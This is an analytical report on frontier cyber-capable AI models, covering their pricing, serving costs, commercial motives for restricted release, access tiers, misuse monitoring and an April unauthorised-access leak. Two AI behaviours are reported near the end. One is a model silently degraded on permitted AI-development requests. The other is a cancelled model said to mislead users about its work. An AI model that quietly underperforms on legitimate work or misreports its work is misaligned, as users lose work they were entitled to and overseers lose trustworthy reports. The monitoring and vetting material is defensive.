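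Large customers may also pay less than the list price, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. Many Glasswing members are among the world's largest buyers of computing, so the list price is probably the most they would pay.

### Credits and the bills for real projects

Glasswing members did not pay at first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and the $25/$125 price was to apply only afterwards. At that price, the full $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens, or about 14 trillion tokens in the agent's mix above. Split equally among the roughly 50 original organisations, the credits would be worth $2 million each.

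One attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack would cost $716 on Mythos Preview, if it used the institute's limit of 100 million tokens in the example agent's mix. A member with $2 million could have paid for about 2,800 such attempts. At the model's success rate of 3 in 10, each completed attack would have cost at most about $2,400. The same attempt would cost $176 on Mythos 5.2. These figures assume that the institute's agent reused text as often as the example agent does, which is a guess.

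OpenAI has offered defenders ten times as much, $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. That would buy about 175 trillion GPT-6 Cyber tokens in the same mix. But OpenAI has more people to share the credits among, since it counts thousands of security professionals in the programme.

OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel cost about $2,000 for each of the 588 new flaws with a working exploit. It is unclear whether the $1.2 million is the list price of the tokens or what OpenAI itself spent on computing. At list prices, it would buy about 210 billion tokens. If it is OpenAI's own spending, the model probably used several times that many, and an outside customer who repeated the search would pay several million dollars.

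For a company that depends on Linux, even the higher figure is small next to the cost of a serious break-in. Most volunteer projects can't afford it, which is presumably why OpenAI is doing some of this work itself. The Vanguard USA cites an OpenAI researcher who told reporters that the company was giving a significant amount of free computing to open-source code. Neither the credits nor the token bill covers the time people spend checking each finding and installing the fix.

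Security teams have usually bought tools at a price they know in advance, but spending on a model that bills by the token has no natural limit, because a longer search may always find another flaw. Forrester predicted that OpenAI's Daybreak would not make security cheaper, arguing that it raises the standard companies have to meet and then "bills you per token to meet it". Prices have since fallen, but a team that responds by searching more code may spend as much as before.

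### What it costs to serve the model

Neither company publishes what it spends to run a model for a customer. Outsiders can estimate that cost from the hardware, but they first have to guess the model's size. An estimate for Mythos 5 from the summer of 2026 shows the method and how much it depends on guesses.

The estimate starts with the training run. Anthropic probably had computing power equal to about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in late 2025. Dividing this sensibly between a bigger model and more training text would produce a model of around 10 trillion parameters. Models of this kind use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate assumes 1.3 trillion. Anthropic has confirmed neither parameter count.

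Reading input is cheap because chips can process many tokens of a request at once. Each input token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a million tokens take 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Nvidia's GB300 chip can do 5 × 10^15 a second. Assuming servers achieve 60% of that rate, one chip reads a million tokens in 867 seconds, or 0.24 chip-hours.

Writing costs much more, since the model produces only a few tokens at a time. Before each small group of tokens, the chips must read through the model's active memory, which has two parts:

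- **The record of the conversation.** The estimate supposes conversations of 500,000 tokens on average and 230 kilobytes of stored data per token, which makes 115 gigabytes per conversation.
- **The weights.** At one byte per parameter these take up 10 terabytes, about half the memory of a rack of 72 chips. The other half holds 87 conversations, which share the work of reading the weights, so each bears another 115 gigabytes.

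Each pass therefore reads 230 gigabytes per conversation. If a pass yields three tokens, a million output tokens need about 333,000 passes and 77 million gigabytes of reading. A GB300 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, and the estimate assumes it reaches 70% of that. At that speed, the reading takes 3.8 chip-hours, sixteen times as much as for a million input tokens.

Companies that signed multi-year contracts for these chips in late 2025 paid about $3.30 per chip-hour. At that rate, the chip time costs $0.79 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 sold for $10 and $50, so the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing, is 92% on fresh input and 75% on output.

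In the worked bill for Mythos 5, the 98,000 fresh input tokens would cost Anthropic about 8 cents and the 20,000 output tokens 25 cents. The estimate treats cached input as free to serve, which is roughly right, though storing the text takes some memory. Anthropic would spend 33 cents to earn $2.86, a margin of 89%. The margin stays between 88% and 89% if the cached share of input varies from 80% to 95%.

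The chip speeds are published and the rental price comes from market reports, but the model's size, the length of the conversations, the three tokens per pass and both efficiency figures are assumptions. The 230 kilobytes per token may be the least certain input. Among models with public designs, this figure varies about twentyfold even after allowing for their size, and the estimate uses a value in between. The conclusion is more certain than the inputs, because the margin on Mythos 5 would still be 66% if the true cost were three times the estimate.

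SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, reached similar numbers. It estimated Anthropic's margin on running its models at above 70% in April, on Claude Opus 4.8 through the API at above 80% in June, and on the API as a whole at above 85% in July. The hardware method used for Mythos 5 gives 83% to 84% for Opus 4.8. This agreement is weaker support than a fully independent estimate would provide, because the Mythos 5 estimate uses some of SemiAnalysis's hardware figures.

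Margins have probably shrunk since then. By the summer, a three-year contract for a GB300 cost $3.96 per chip-hour, and in November Anthropic cut its prices by another fifth. If Mythos 5.2 is the same size as Mythos 5 and runs equally efficiently, Anthropic's gross margin on the worked bill is now about 78%. Gross margin excludes spending on training, research and staff, so a company with margins this high can still lose money.

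### Why Mythos Preview cost so much

The April price could have reflected high serving costs, a shortage of chips, or a lack of competitors with comparable models. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Anthropic's draft announcement, which leaked before the launch, called the model "very expensive for us to serve", according to the vendor blog WaveSpeed. But if Mythos Preview was the size guessed for Mythos 5 and ran on the same chips, the usage billed at $7.16 in the worked example would have cost 33 cents to serve, a margin of 95%. For the margin to be 70%, serving would have had to cost more than six times that estimate. Older racks with less memory might account for part of the difference, since operators would have to spread a model this large over several of them. Anthropic's prices have fallen before, from $15/$75 for Opus 4.1 to $5/$25 for Opus 4.5, possibly because better chips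 arrived. Serving costs probably explain some of the April price, but they would explain most of it only if the hardware was very poor.

A chip shortage is a poor explanation for the model's high original price. Anthropic was already limiting demand by choosing its customers, so it had less need to limit demand through price. In June it cut the price by 60% as it opened the model to everyone, even though it was still short of computing capacity. On launch day, it announced that subscription plans would include Fable 5 for only two weeks and that it would restore access when capacity allowed. If scarcity had set the price, the price should have risen then, unless a great deal of new capacity had arrived. This doesn't settle whether the shortage also influenced the decision to restrict the model.

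Competition has moved prices in this business. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, to $2/$8, after Google had sold a model of similar performance for much less (The Decoder, *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*). In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on sale at the same price as Anthropic's Fable 5, and in November both companies moved to $8/$40. Their models and chips differ, so their costs are unlikely to match to the dollar, and they are probably watching each other's prices. In April, however, Anthropic had no rival to watch, because no other company sold a model that could finish the institute's network attack. The largest cut still came in June, three months before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so any competitive pressure then came from rivals Anthropic expected.

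Another likely reason is that Anthropic did not intend many customers to pay the April price. Credits covered substantial use during the preview, and within two months Anthropic let every user of Mythos Preview move to Mythos 5, which was comparable or better at 40% of the price. The high list price also made the credits look more generous. The 14 trillion tokens that $100 million could buy in April would have cost $40 million at the June price. Serving them would have cost Anthropic about $5 million by the hardware estimate, or perhaps $30 million if the older chips were six times less efficient.

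## Commercial reasons to sell to a few

If the serving-cost estimates are roughly right, Anthropic gave up a lot of money by selling Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. Some observers have suggested commercial reasons for doing so. The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) listed three: a restricted model is harder for rivals to copy, a developer short of computing power can add customers as capacity allows, and power shifts from the makers of apps back to the makers of models. It also called exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool". Others expect developers to go further and keep their best models for their own products.

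A company can have several motives at once, and outsiders can't observe them directly. But outsiders can work out whom a company with each motive would probably admit and when it would probably stop restricting access, then compare that with what Anthropic and OpenAI did.

### Too few chips

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it could serve the model reliably. According to the technology news site The Information, Anthropic also wrote in a leaked draft announcement that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and Claude was already becoming less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. Anthropic had also begun to limit use of Claude at busy times of day.

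Anthropic denied that it was limiting access to Mythos for lack of computing power. At the start of May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government opposed giving the model to more companies because Anthropic lacked the computing power. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson replied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A few days later, at a company event in New York, chief executive Dario Amodei called the worry "a straight misconception". He said Mythos used "a very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's computing power and the company could easily raise that by three or ten times, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*.

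These replies do not refute the Financial Times report, because they address a narrower question. Amodei was responding to the concern that government agencies and companies could not all search for vulnerabilities with Mythos at the same time. A model with so few customers will use a tiny fraction of a large company's chips, almost regardless of how much computing power each query needs. Ten times as much use might mean 500 organisations, which is still far from a general release.

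A shortage of chips is a good reason to charge a high price, but it isn't enough to explain turning away customers who would have paid it. By the serving-cost estimates, Mythos 5 earned Anthropic about $8.70 for each dollar of chip time, and the smaller Opus 4.8 earned about $6. A company that is short of chips should use them where they earn the most, so Anthropic should have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay and rationed Opus if necessary. At the April price, Mythos Preview would have earned nearly $22 per dollar of chip time if it cost no more to serve than Mythos 5. Its serving cost would have had to be about 3.6 times the estimate before Anthropic did better by selling Opus.

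The explanation could still work if Anthropic had plenty of chips but few of the right kind. On older racks with less memory, a model of the size guessed for Mythos 5 could plausibly cost more than 3.6 times the estimate to serve. Anthropic had ordered large numbers of Google's newest chips, but they were due to arrive during 2026. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes how the company moves work between several makers' chips. That flexibility would ease such a shortage, but it doesn't mean that every chip runs a very large model equally well.

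Average margins also don't reflect peak demand. Anthropic pays for its chips round the clock, but many of its customers work at the same time of day. A popular launch could overload the servers on a weekday morning and interrupt service for businesses that already depend on Claude. Losing some of them might cost Anthropic more than the new model brings in.

Anthropic also had good reason to distrust its own forecasts. Amodei said in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth in computing over a year. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it by 80 in a year. Tenfold annual growth is about 1.8-fold growth per quarter, so if Anthropic planned for sales and computing to grow together, sales at the end of March were around 70% above plan. Amodei added that a company with enough demand can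 get more computing power, though it "might just take a month or two". Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, which is consistent with waiting for more computing power but also with spending that time improving its filters.

The margins above apply to customers who pay by the token, but subscribers pay a fixed fee. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 plan gives the customer $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. Even at the 89% margin estimated for Mythos 5, serving that many tokens would cost about $900. Heavy subscribers therefore lose Anthropic money, and a shortage of chips makes serving them even more expensive. That probably explains why Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks. It doesn't explain the restriction in April, because Anthropic could have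 sold Mythos Preview to everyone by the token without including it in subscriptions. The shortage may well have affected when Anthropic widened access, but it seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the restriction.

### Copying, leverage and publicity

A developer with plenty of chips might still restrict a model to stop others distilling it. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, and The Economist argued that the surest defence is to deny such companies access. Thompson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that competitors, mostly Chinese, distil after release into models they offer as free downloads. If the copying can begin only when a model goes on sale, each month of restriction delays cheap imitations by up to a month.

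But Anthropic had narrower ways to stop copying. It had already cut off customers in China, which Amodei told Bloomberg cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant share of revenue. It also screens traffic for distillation attempts. If copying had been the main worry, it would have been odd to choose customers for their role in cybersecurity, since a hospital or a law firm is no more likely to distil a model than a bank is. Whatever protection the restriction gave also ended after nine weeks, when Fable 5 went on general sale. A company that cared only about safety would also want to prevent distillation, because a copy can have much of the original's hacking ability and none of its filters.

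Apps such as the coding tool Cursor let users switch between different companies' models. Businesses like this because it avoids dependence on one supplier. But if a developer withholds a model from these apps, customers who want it may move to the developer's own tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Developers have used access to their models against app makers. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it. The investor Tunguz reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, after SpaceX, which develops competing models, bought Cursor. But the developers were selling these models to everyone else, so a developer doesn't need a restricted release to apply this kind of pressure.

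Restricting a model gives its developer leverage over app makers only if the developer's own tools offer the model and other apps can't. In April, ordinary customers of both Claude Code and Cursor had no access to Mythos Preview. App makers have since been able to get Fable 5 through the OpenRouter marketplace. Anthropic therefore gained little bargaining power from Glasswing, although it would gain a lot by offering a later model only inside Claude Code.

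The publicity from a restricted release is easier to see. JPMorganChase was the only bank on Glasswing's first list, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could join, The Economist reported. In May JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, appeared beside Amodei at Anthropic's event and praised the company for "giving people a chance to study it", an endorsement few advertisers could buy. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a post in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, accuses the industry of following the same pattern of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

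Seven years goes back to GPT-2, and the sequence of events does match. But a careful developer would also warn about a new model, hold it back while it learned more, and release it once the danger looked smaller or the safeguards better, so the sequence alone can't show whether the motive was marketing or caution. Dave Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, noted that suspicion of Anthropic's motives grew as outside analyses suggested that Mythos might be less fearsome than advertised. The AI Security Institute's results, which showed a clear lead on long attacks, make it hard to call the warning invented, but an accurate warning can still be good advertising, as Anthropic surely knew.

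### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer could also stop selling its best model and use it to build products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in the summer of 2026, argues that this choice depends on the number of rivals. If one or two companies are far ahead, they do best by selling their models at a high markup. If five, six or seven are roughly level, competition pushes down the price of models, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products and owns the chips to run them. The article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having a narrow lead. A company in that position will eventually have to compete on products, so it might keep its newest model to itself and build products that competitors with older models can't.

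Whether this would be profitable depends on how long the product advantage lasts after rivals have caught up on the model. In May, Amodei estimated that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic, and Chinese ones six to twelve. Three months is enough to launch a product, especially with AI writing the code, but rivals could soon use their own comparable models to imitate it. Meanwhile, the company would lose most of its API revenue, which the article concedes is a serious cost for businesses preparing to sell shares to the public. A close competitor would gladly serve the customers it dropped. Having more rivals reduces what a company earns by selling its model, but also what it gains by keeping the model to itself.

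Sam Altman of OpenAI rejected hoarding in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He repeated the worry in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). He had little choice but to tell his customers this, so OpenAI's releases are better evidence. On 2 September Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), and the next day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Every developer has better models internally than it sells, because testing takes time. A company that was hoarding would keep a general model internal long after testing ended, and neither company is known to have done this. In November both were selling their newest general models, Fable 5.2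 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to anyone.

Thompson expects a milder version, in which Anthropic sells more products built for particular kinds of work and gradually restricts the API, citing safety. That would be harder to detect, because Anthropic would have a plausible reason for each step.

### What a delay costs

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, made the commercial case against restriction in June. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that developers recover a significant part of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He added that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American AI companies can sell to the whole world. Nobody, he wrote, builds a $100 billion data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow". Ball was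 criticising delays imposed by the government, but his argument about lost revenue also applies to delays a company chooses. He had an interest in the matter, as he was joining OpenAI around that time (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

Suppose a model can earn high margins for 17 weeks, with sales spread evenly, and that this period ends on a fixed date because rivals work to their own schedules. A two-week delay then loses about 12% of the revenue (2/17), and a nine-week delay loses just over half (9/17).

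But if Anthropic could use all the chips to serve Opus 4.8 during the delay, they would earn about $6 per dollar of chip time instead of $8.70, and the company would lose only about 30% of the revenue from the delayed weeks. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Two-week delay | Nine-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Even sales over 17 weeks | 12% | 53% |
| Even sales over 13 weeks | 15% | 69% |
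| 17 weeks, sales rising steadily from zero at launch | 22% | 78% |
| 17 weeks, sales falling steadily to zero after launch | 1% | 28% |
| Even sales over 17 weeks, chips fully used on an older model | 4% | 16% |

The table's estimate depends most on the assumption that the profitable period ends on a fixed date. If rivals catch up mainly by distilling the model, they can't start until it goes on sale, so a delay postpones the profitable period without shortening it much. In practice rivals both distill and make progress on their own, so the true loss from a delay is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

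The same calculation can be made for Anthropic. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI began releasing Astra, at the same price as Fable 5, on 3 September, about 21 weeks later. The restriction took up nine of those weeks, or more than two fifths, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had probably narrowed the lead before September. So Amodei was probably right to tell Bloomberg that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. But if demand for Opus was strong enough to keep every chip busy, the loss falls to about an eighth of the period's revenue. The chip shortage may therefore have made restriction much cheaper for Anthropic, and some publicity and protection from copying could have made up for a good part of the smaller loss.

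### Telling the motives apart

Thompson thinks Anthropic's caution over Mythos may have been justified and that its leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments. But he says their policies keep turning out to be good for business, which he ironically calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. If he is correct, neither Anthropic's sincerity nor a policy's profitability can show whether safety or profit drives the policy. The informative cases are those in which the two conflict.

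In June, the government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If selling to a few customers were profitable in itself, the companies could have used the restrictions to justify continuing to do it. Instead, Anthropic disputed the order that led it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 but called it temporary and did not want such limits to become usual. Both companies evidently expected to earn more from a general sale. This is good evidence against exclusivity as a way to make money, but weaker evidence about safety, since Anthropic was also defending its judgement that Fable 5's filters were adequate.

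Anthropic's prices are also evidence that it does not restrict access in order to profit from a model's rarity. A company doing that would charge more for the model, and Anthropic now charges approved customers no premium. OpenAI's conduct is more ambiguous, because it does charge a premium for GPT-6 Cyber.

The timing of Fable 5's release doesn't fit any explanation neatly. Anthropic was still rationing subscribers because it was short of chips, so it clearly wasn't waiting until it had enough for everyone. But its judgement of its own safeguards also changed within a week, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the filters suddenly improved or Anthropic decided to start earning money.

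Commercial motives are easiest to suspect in a less noticed part of that launch. Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, without telling the users affected. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The worry about a race may be sincere, but the restriction hindered Anthropic's competitors, who had no way to notice or complain. After criticism, Anthropic changed the rule so that Opus 4.8 answers these requests and the user is told.

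Anthropic also loosened its rule on storing customers' traffic. Thompson had expected the company instead to eventually drop its promise not to train on the stored data, since records of real work are valuable for improving models.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, which was probably the most expensive decision either company has made for a stated safety reason since April. Safety and commercial motives overlap even here, because a model that misleads users about its work would also have been a bad product.

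## How access programmes choose, check and monitor their customers

Restricting a model protects people only if the developer admits the right customers, notices when one of them misuses the model, and can then shut them out. At first, Anthropic invited organisations whose software many people depend on, while OpenAI checked applicants' identities and planned to admit thousands. Both now run standing programmes in which customers apply for one of several levels of access, though some of the original difference remains.

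### Invitation and application

Anthropic explained its choice of partners most fully in June, when it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. A successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and filled gaps in the first group, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

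These criteria measure how much damage a break-in would do. Choosing large, well-known organisations also made vetting easy, since there is little doubt about who they are. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools like these, and it can't pick that many by hand.

OpenAI planned for many users from the start. In February it launched a pilot that relaxed safeguards for users who verified their identity (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A week after Glasswing began, it announced that it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that nobody should be "picking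 winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

In practice the companies' approaches were more alike than this suggests. Individuals who passed OpenAI's identity check got its existing models with fewer refusals. OpenAI at first gave the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. In October Anthropic extended the programme to Mythos 5.1 and divided it into three tiers. Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription could apply for a later Mythos model.

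Under the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members moved to the top tier without needing new approval for the models then current. New applicants to that tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with the tier below. Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. A water utility invited in June may therefore have access that an identical utility applying today would not get.

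### What applicants have to show

The table compares the current tiers, as Anthropic's updated *Cyber Verification Program* page and OpenAI's help page for Daybreak describe them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Users per customer | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
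| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None, and the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated | None stated |
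| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | None stated | None stated |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access must also describe their work and promise to follow Anthropic's security rules, but Anthropic asks for little else.

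Red Team Access requires a track record. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's own attack team has to provide evidence of the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

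OpenAI publishes much less about what it looks for in applicants. An individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI also considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours people who already have some influence in the field and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's April promise of clear, objective criteria. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and customers approved for Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

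In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation access. It said it considered whether the organisation's main business was defence against attacks, whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and whether someone could divert the model to other uses. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the abilities on or use them for other purposes. The updated page omits this list.

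Neither company states in its programme rules which countries' applicants it rejects or what share of applications it accepts. A rejected applicant therefore can't tell whether the problem was a missing document or something it can't change. Anthropic offers no appeal, but applicants can reapply after seven days.

### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in popular web programming software. GPT-5.5 with ordinary access responded to a request for a working exploit with a warning or a refusal. With approved defender access, it provided the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It refused to use the exploit on a live website, even with approved access, and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with that request, built the tool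 and tried it on the test server.

In August, OpenAI compared its access levels using requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because OpenAI switches off the separate filters for Blue customers, but the model's own training still makes it refuse. The test covers work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it understates how much Blue helps someone who analyses malware.

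Approval as a Blue customer reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue customers therefore have to choose between OpenAI's best general model with all its filters and a weaker one with fewer. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser treatment of Astra to them.

Anthropic gives all three tiers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, but varies which cybersecurity filters it lifts. It bans everyone from some uses, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that flood a system until it stops responding. The filters still sometimes block approved customers by mistake, and Anthropic says it is working to reduce this.

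Both companies limit how customers can use a model to serve their own clients, because a customer who built a product on it could give access to unvetted people. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm sells. In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model and give the client only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products, and directs firms that want to serve others to a separate partner programme.

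### Logins, devices and networks

Attackers can get around the vetting by stealing an approved user's credentials. If a fake login page tricks the user into typing in a code from a text message, the attacker can enter that code on the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware key that plugs into a computer, respond only to the real site, so the fake page collects nothing the attacker can use.

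OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one physical key, and does not accept a passkey that exists only in software. It also turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may never get back into their accounts.

Anthropic sets stricter requirements for higher tiers. Defense customers must use a second login factor and replace their API keys (the long passwords that let software reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December they must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team customers must also use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network connections and run background checks. Specialized customers must add single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

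Much of the checking relies on organisations attesting that they have the controls. Anthropic's software can check some of the rules directly. It keeps a customer's workspace inactive until its settings comply, and if a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The software can't directly confirm that a company ran the background checks.

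By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Someone who stole a customer's API key would also need access to the customer's network to use it.

### Records and alarms

After granting a customer access, the developer needs to notice misuse, and checking one request at a time may not be enough. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each request could come from a defender, but together they look worrying. A system that deletes each request after checking it can't connect them.

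This is why Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. Channel Insider reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Those customers are businesses whose agreements with Anthropic require it to delete their text as soon as Claude has answered. The rule changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

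When it introduced the rule, Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the stored text, to delete the text after 30 days in almost all cases and not to train models on it. Its *Covered Models* policy, which governs these models, allows it to keep the text longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it. Anthropic can keep conversations that it flags for up to two years.

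Banks, law firms and healthcare companies often can't accept this, because rules limit who may see their data. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any alarm to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

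The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim and wants to know, such as when an outsider steals a bank employee's login or an employee goes rogue. It works much less well if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse, because the alerts go to them. Anthropic's real-time filters and enforcement systems still limit what customers can do, but vetting matters more when the developer leaves investigation to the customer.

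OpenAI kept zero data retention for its most capable models and looked for a way to monitor their use without storing readable text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for such customers examine each interaction separately. Under the new system, Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across related interactions. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Alerting the developer gives better protection against a dishonest customer, but OpenAI has to judge each alert without seeing the text behind it, so it may find false alarms hard to clear.

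OpenAI previewed the system in August, and now requires it for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero retention. Anthropic's alternative was still not generally available in November. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers in its verification programme keep their zero-retention terms with Mythos 5.2. They can therefore use Anthropic's strongest hacking model without the 30-day record that the company considers essential for catching sophisticated attacks. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers more than others, but it does not explain how it decides who is eligible.

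GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match the user's authority, and limits requests that could severely damage essential services. In August it urged customers of its coding tool Codex to turn on an automatic review, which can block a destructive action before the model carries it out, but did not make this compulsory.

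Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove customers who serve outside clients without approval. OpenAI also requires customers to stay within the approved use. Neither company reports on its programme pages how many customers have lost access or why, so outsiders can't tell whether monitoring catches much.

### The first leak

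A handful of people in a private online forum got around Anthropic's controls and gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They were still using it regularly when Bloomberg reported the case about two weeks later. According to Bloomberg, they did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*).

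The misuse argument depends on the developer keeping access within the chosen group, which Anthropic failed to do in April. The failure occurred at a contractor, so even perfect vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. The security rules Anthropic has published since then would make it harder to use a stolen or shared customer login, but they apply to customers, not to the company's own suppliers.

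A larger programme is also more likely to leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June. The 1% is a guess, but a programme with thousands of members should expect some leaks even if each member is very careful.

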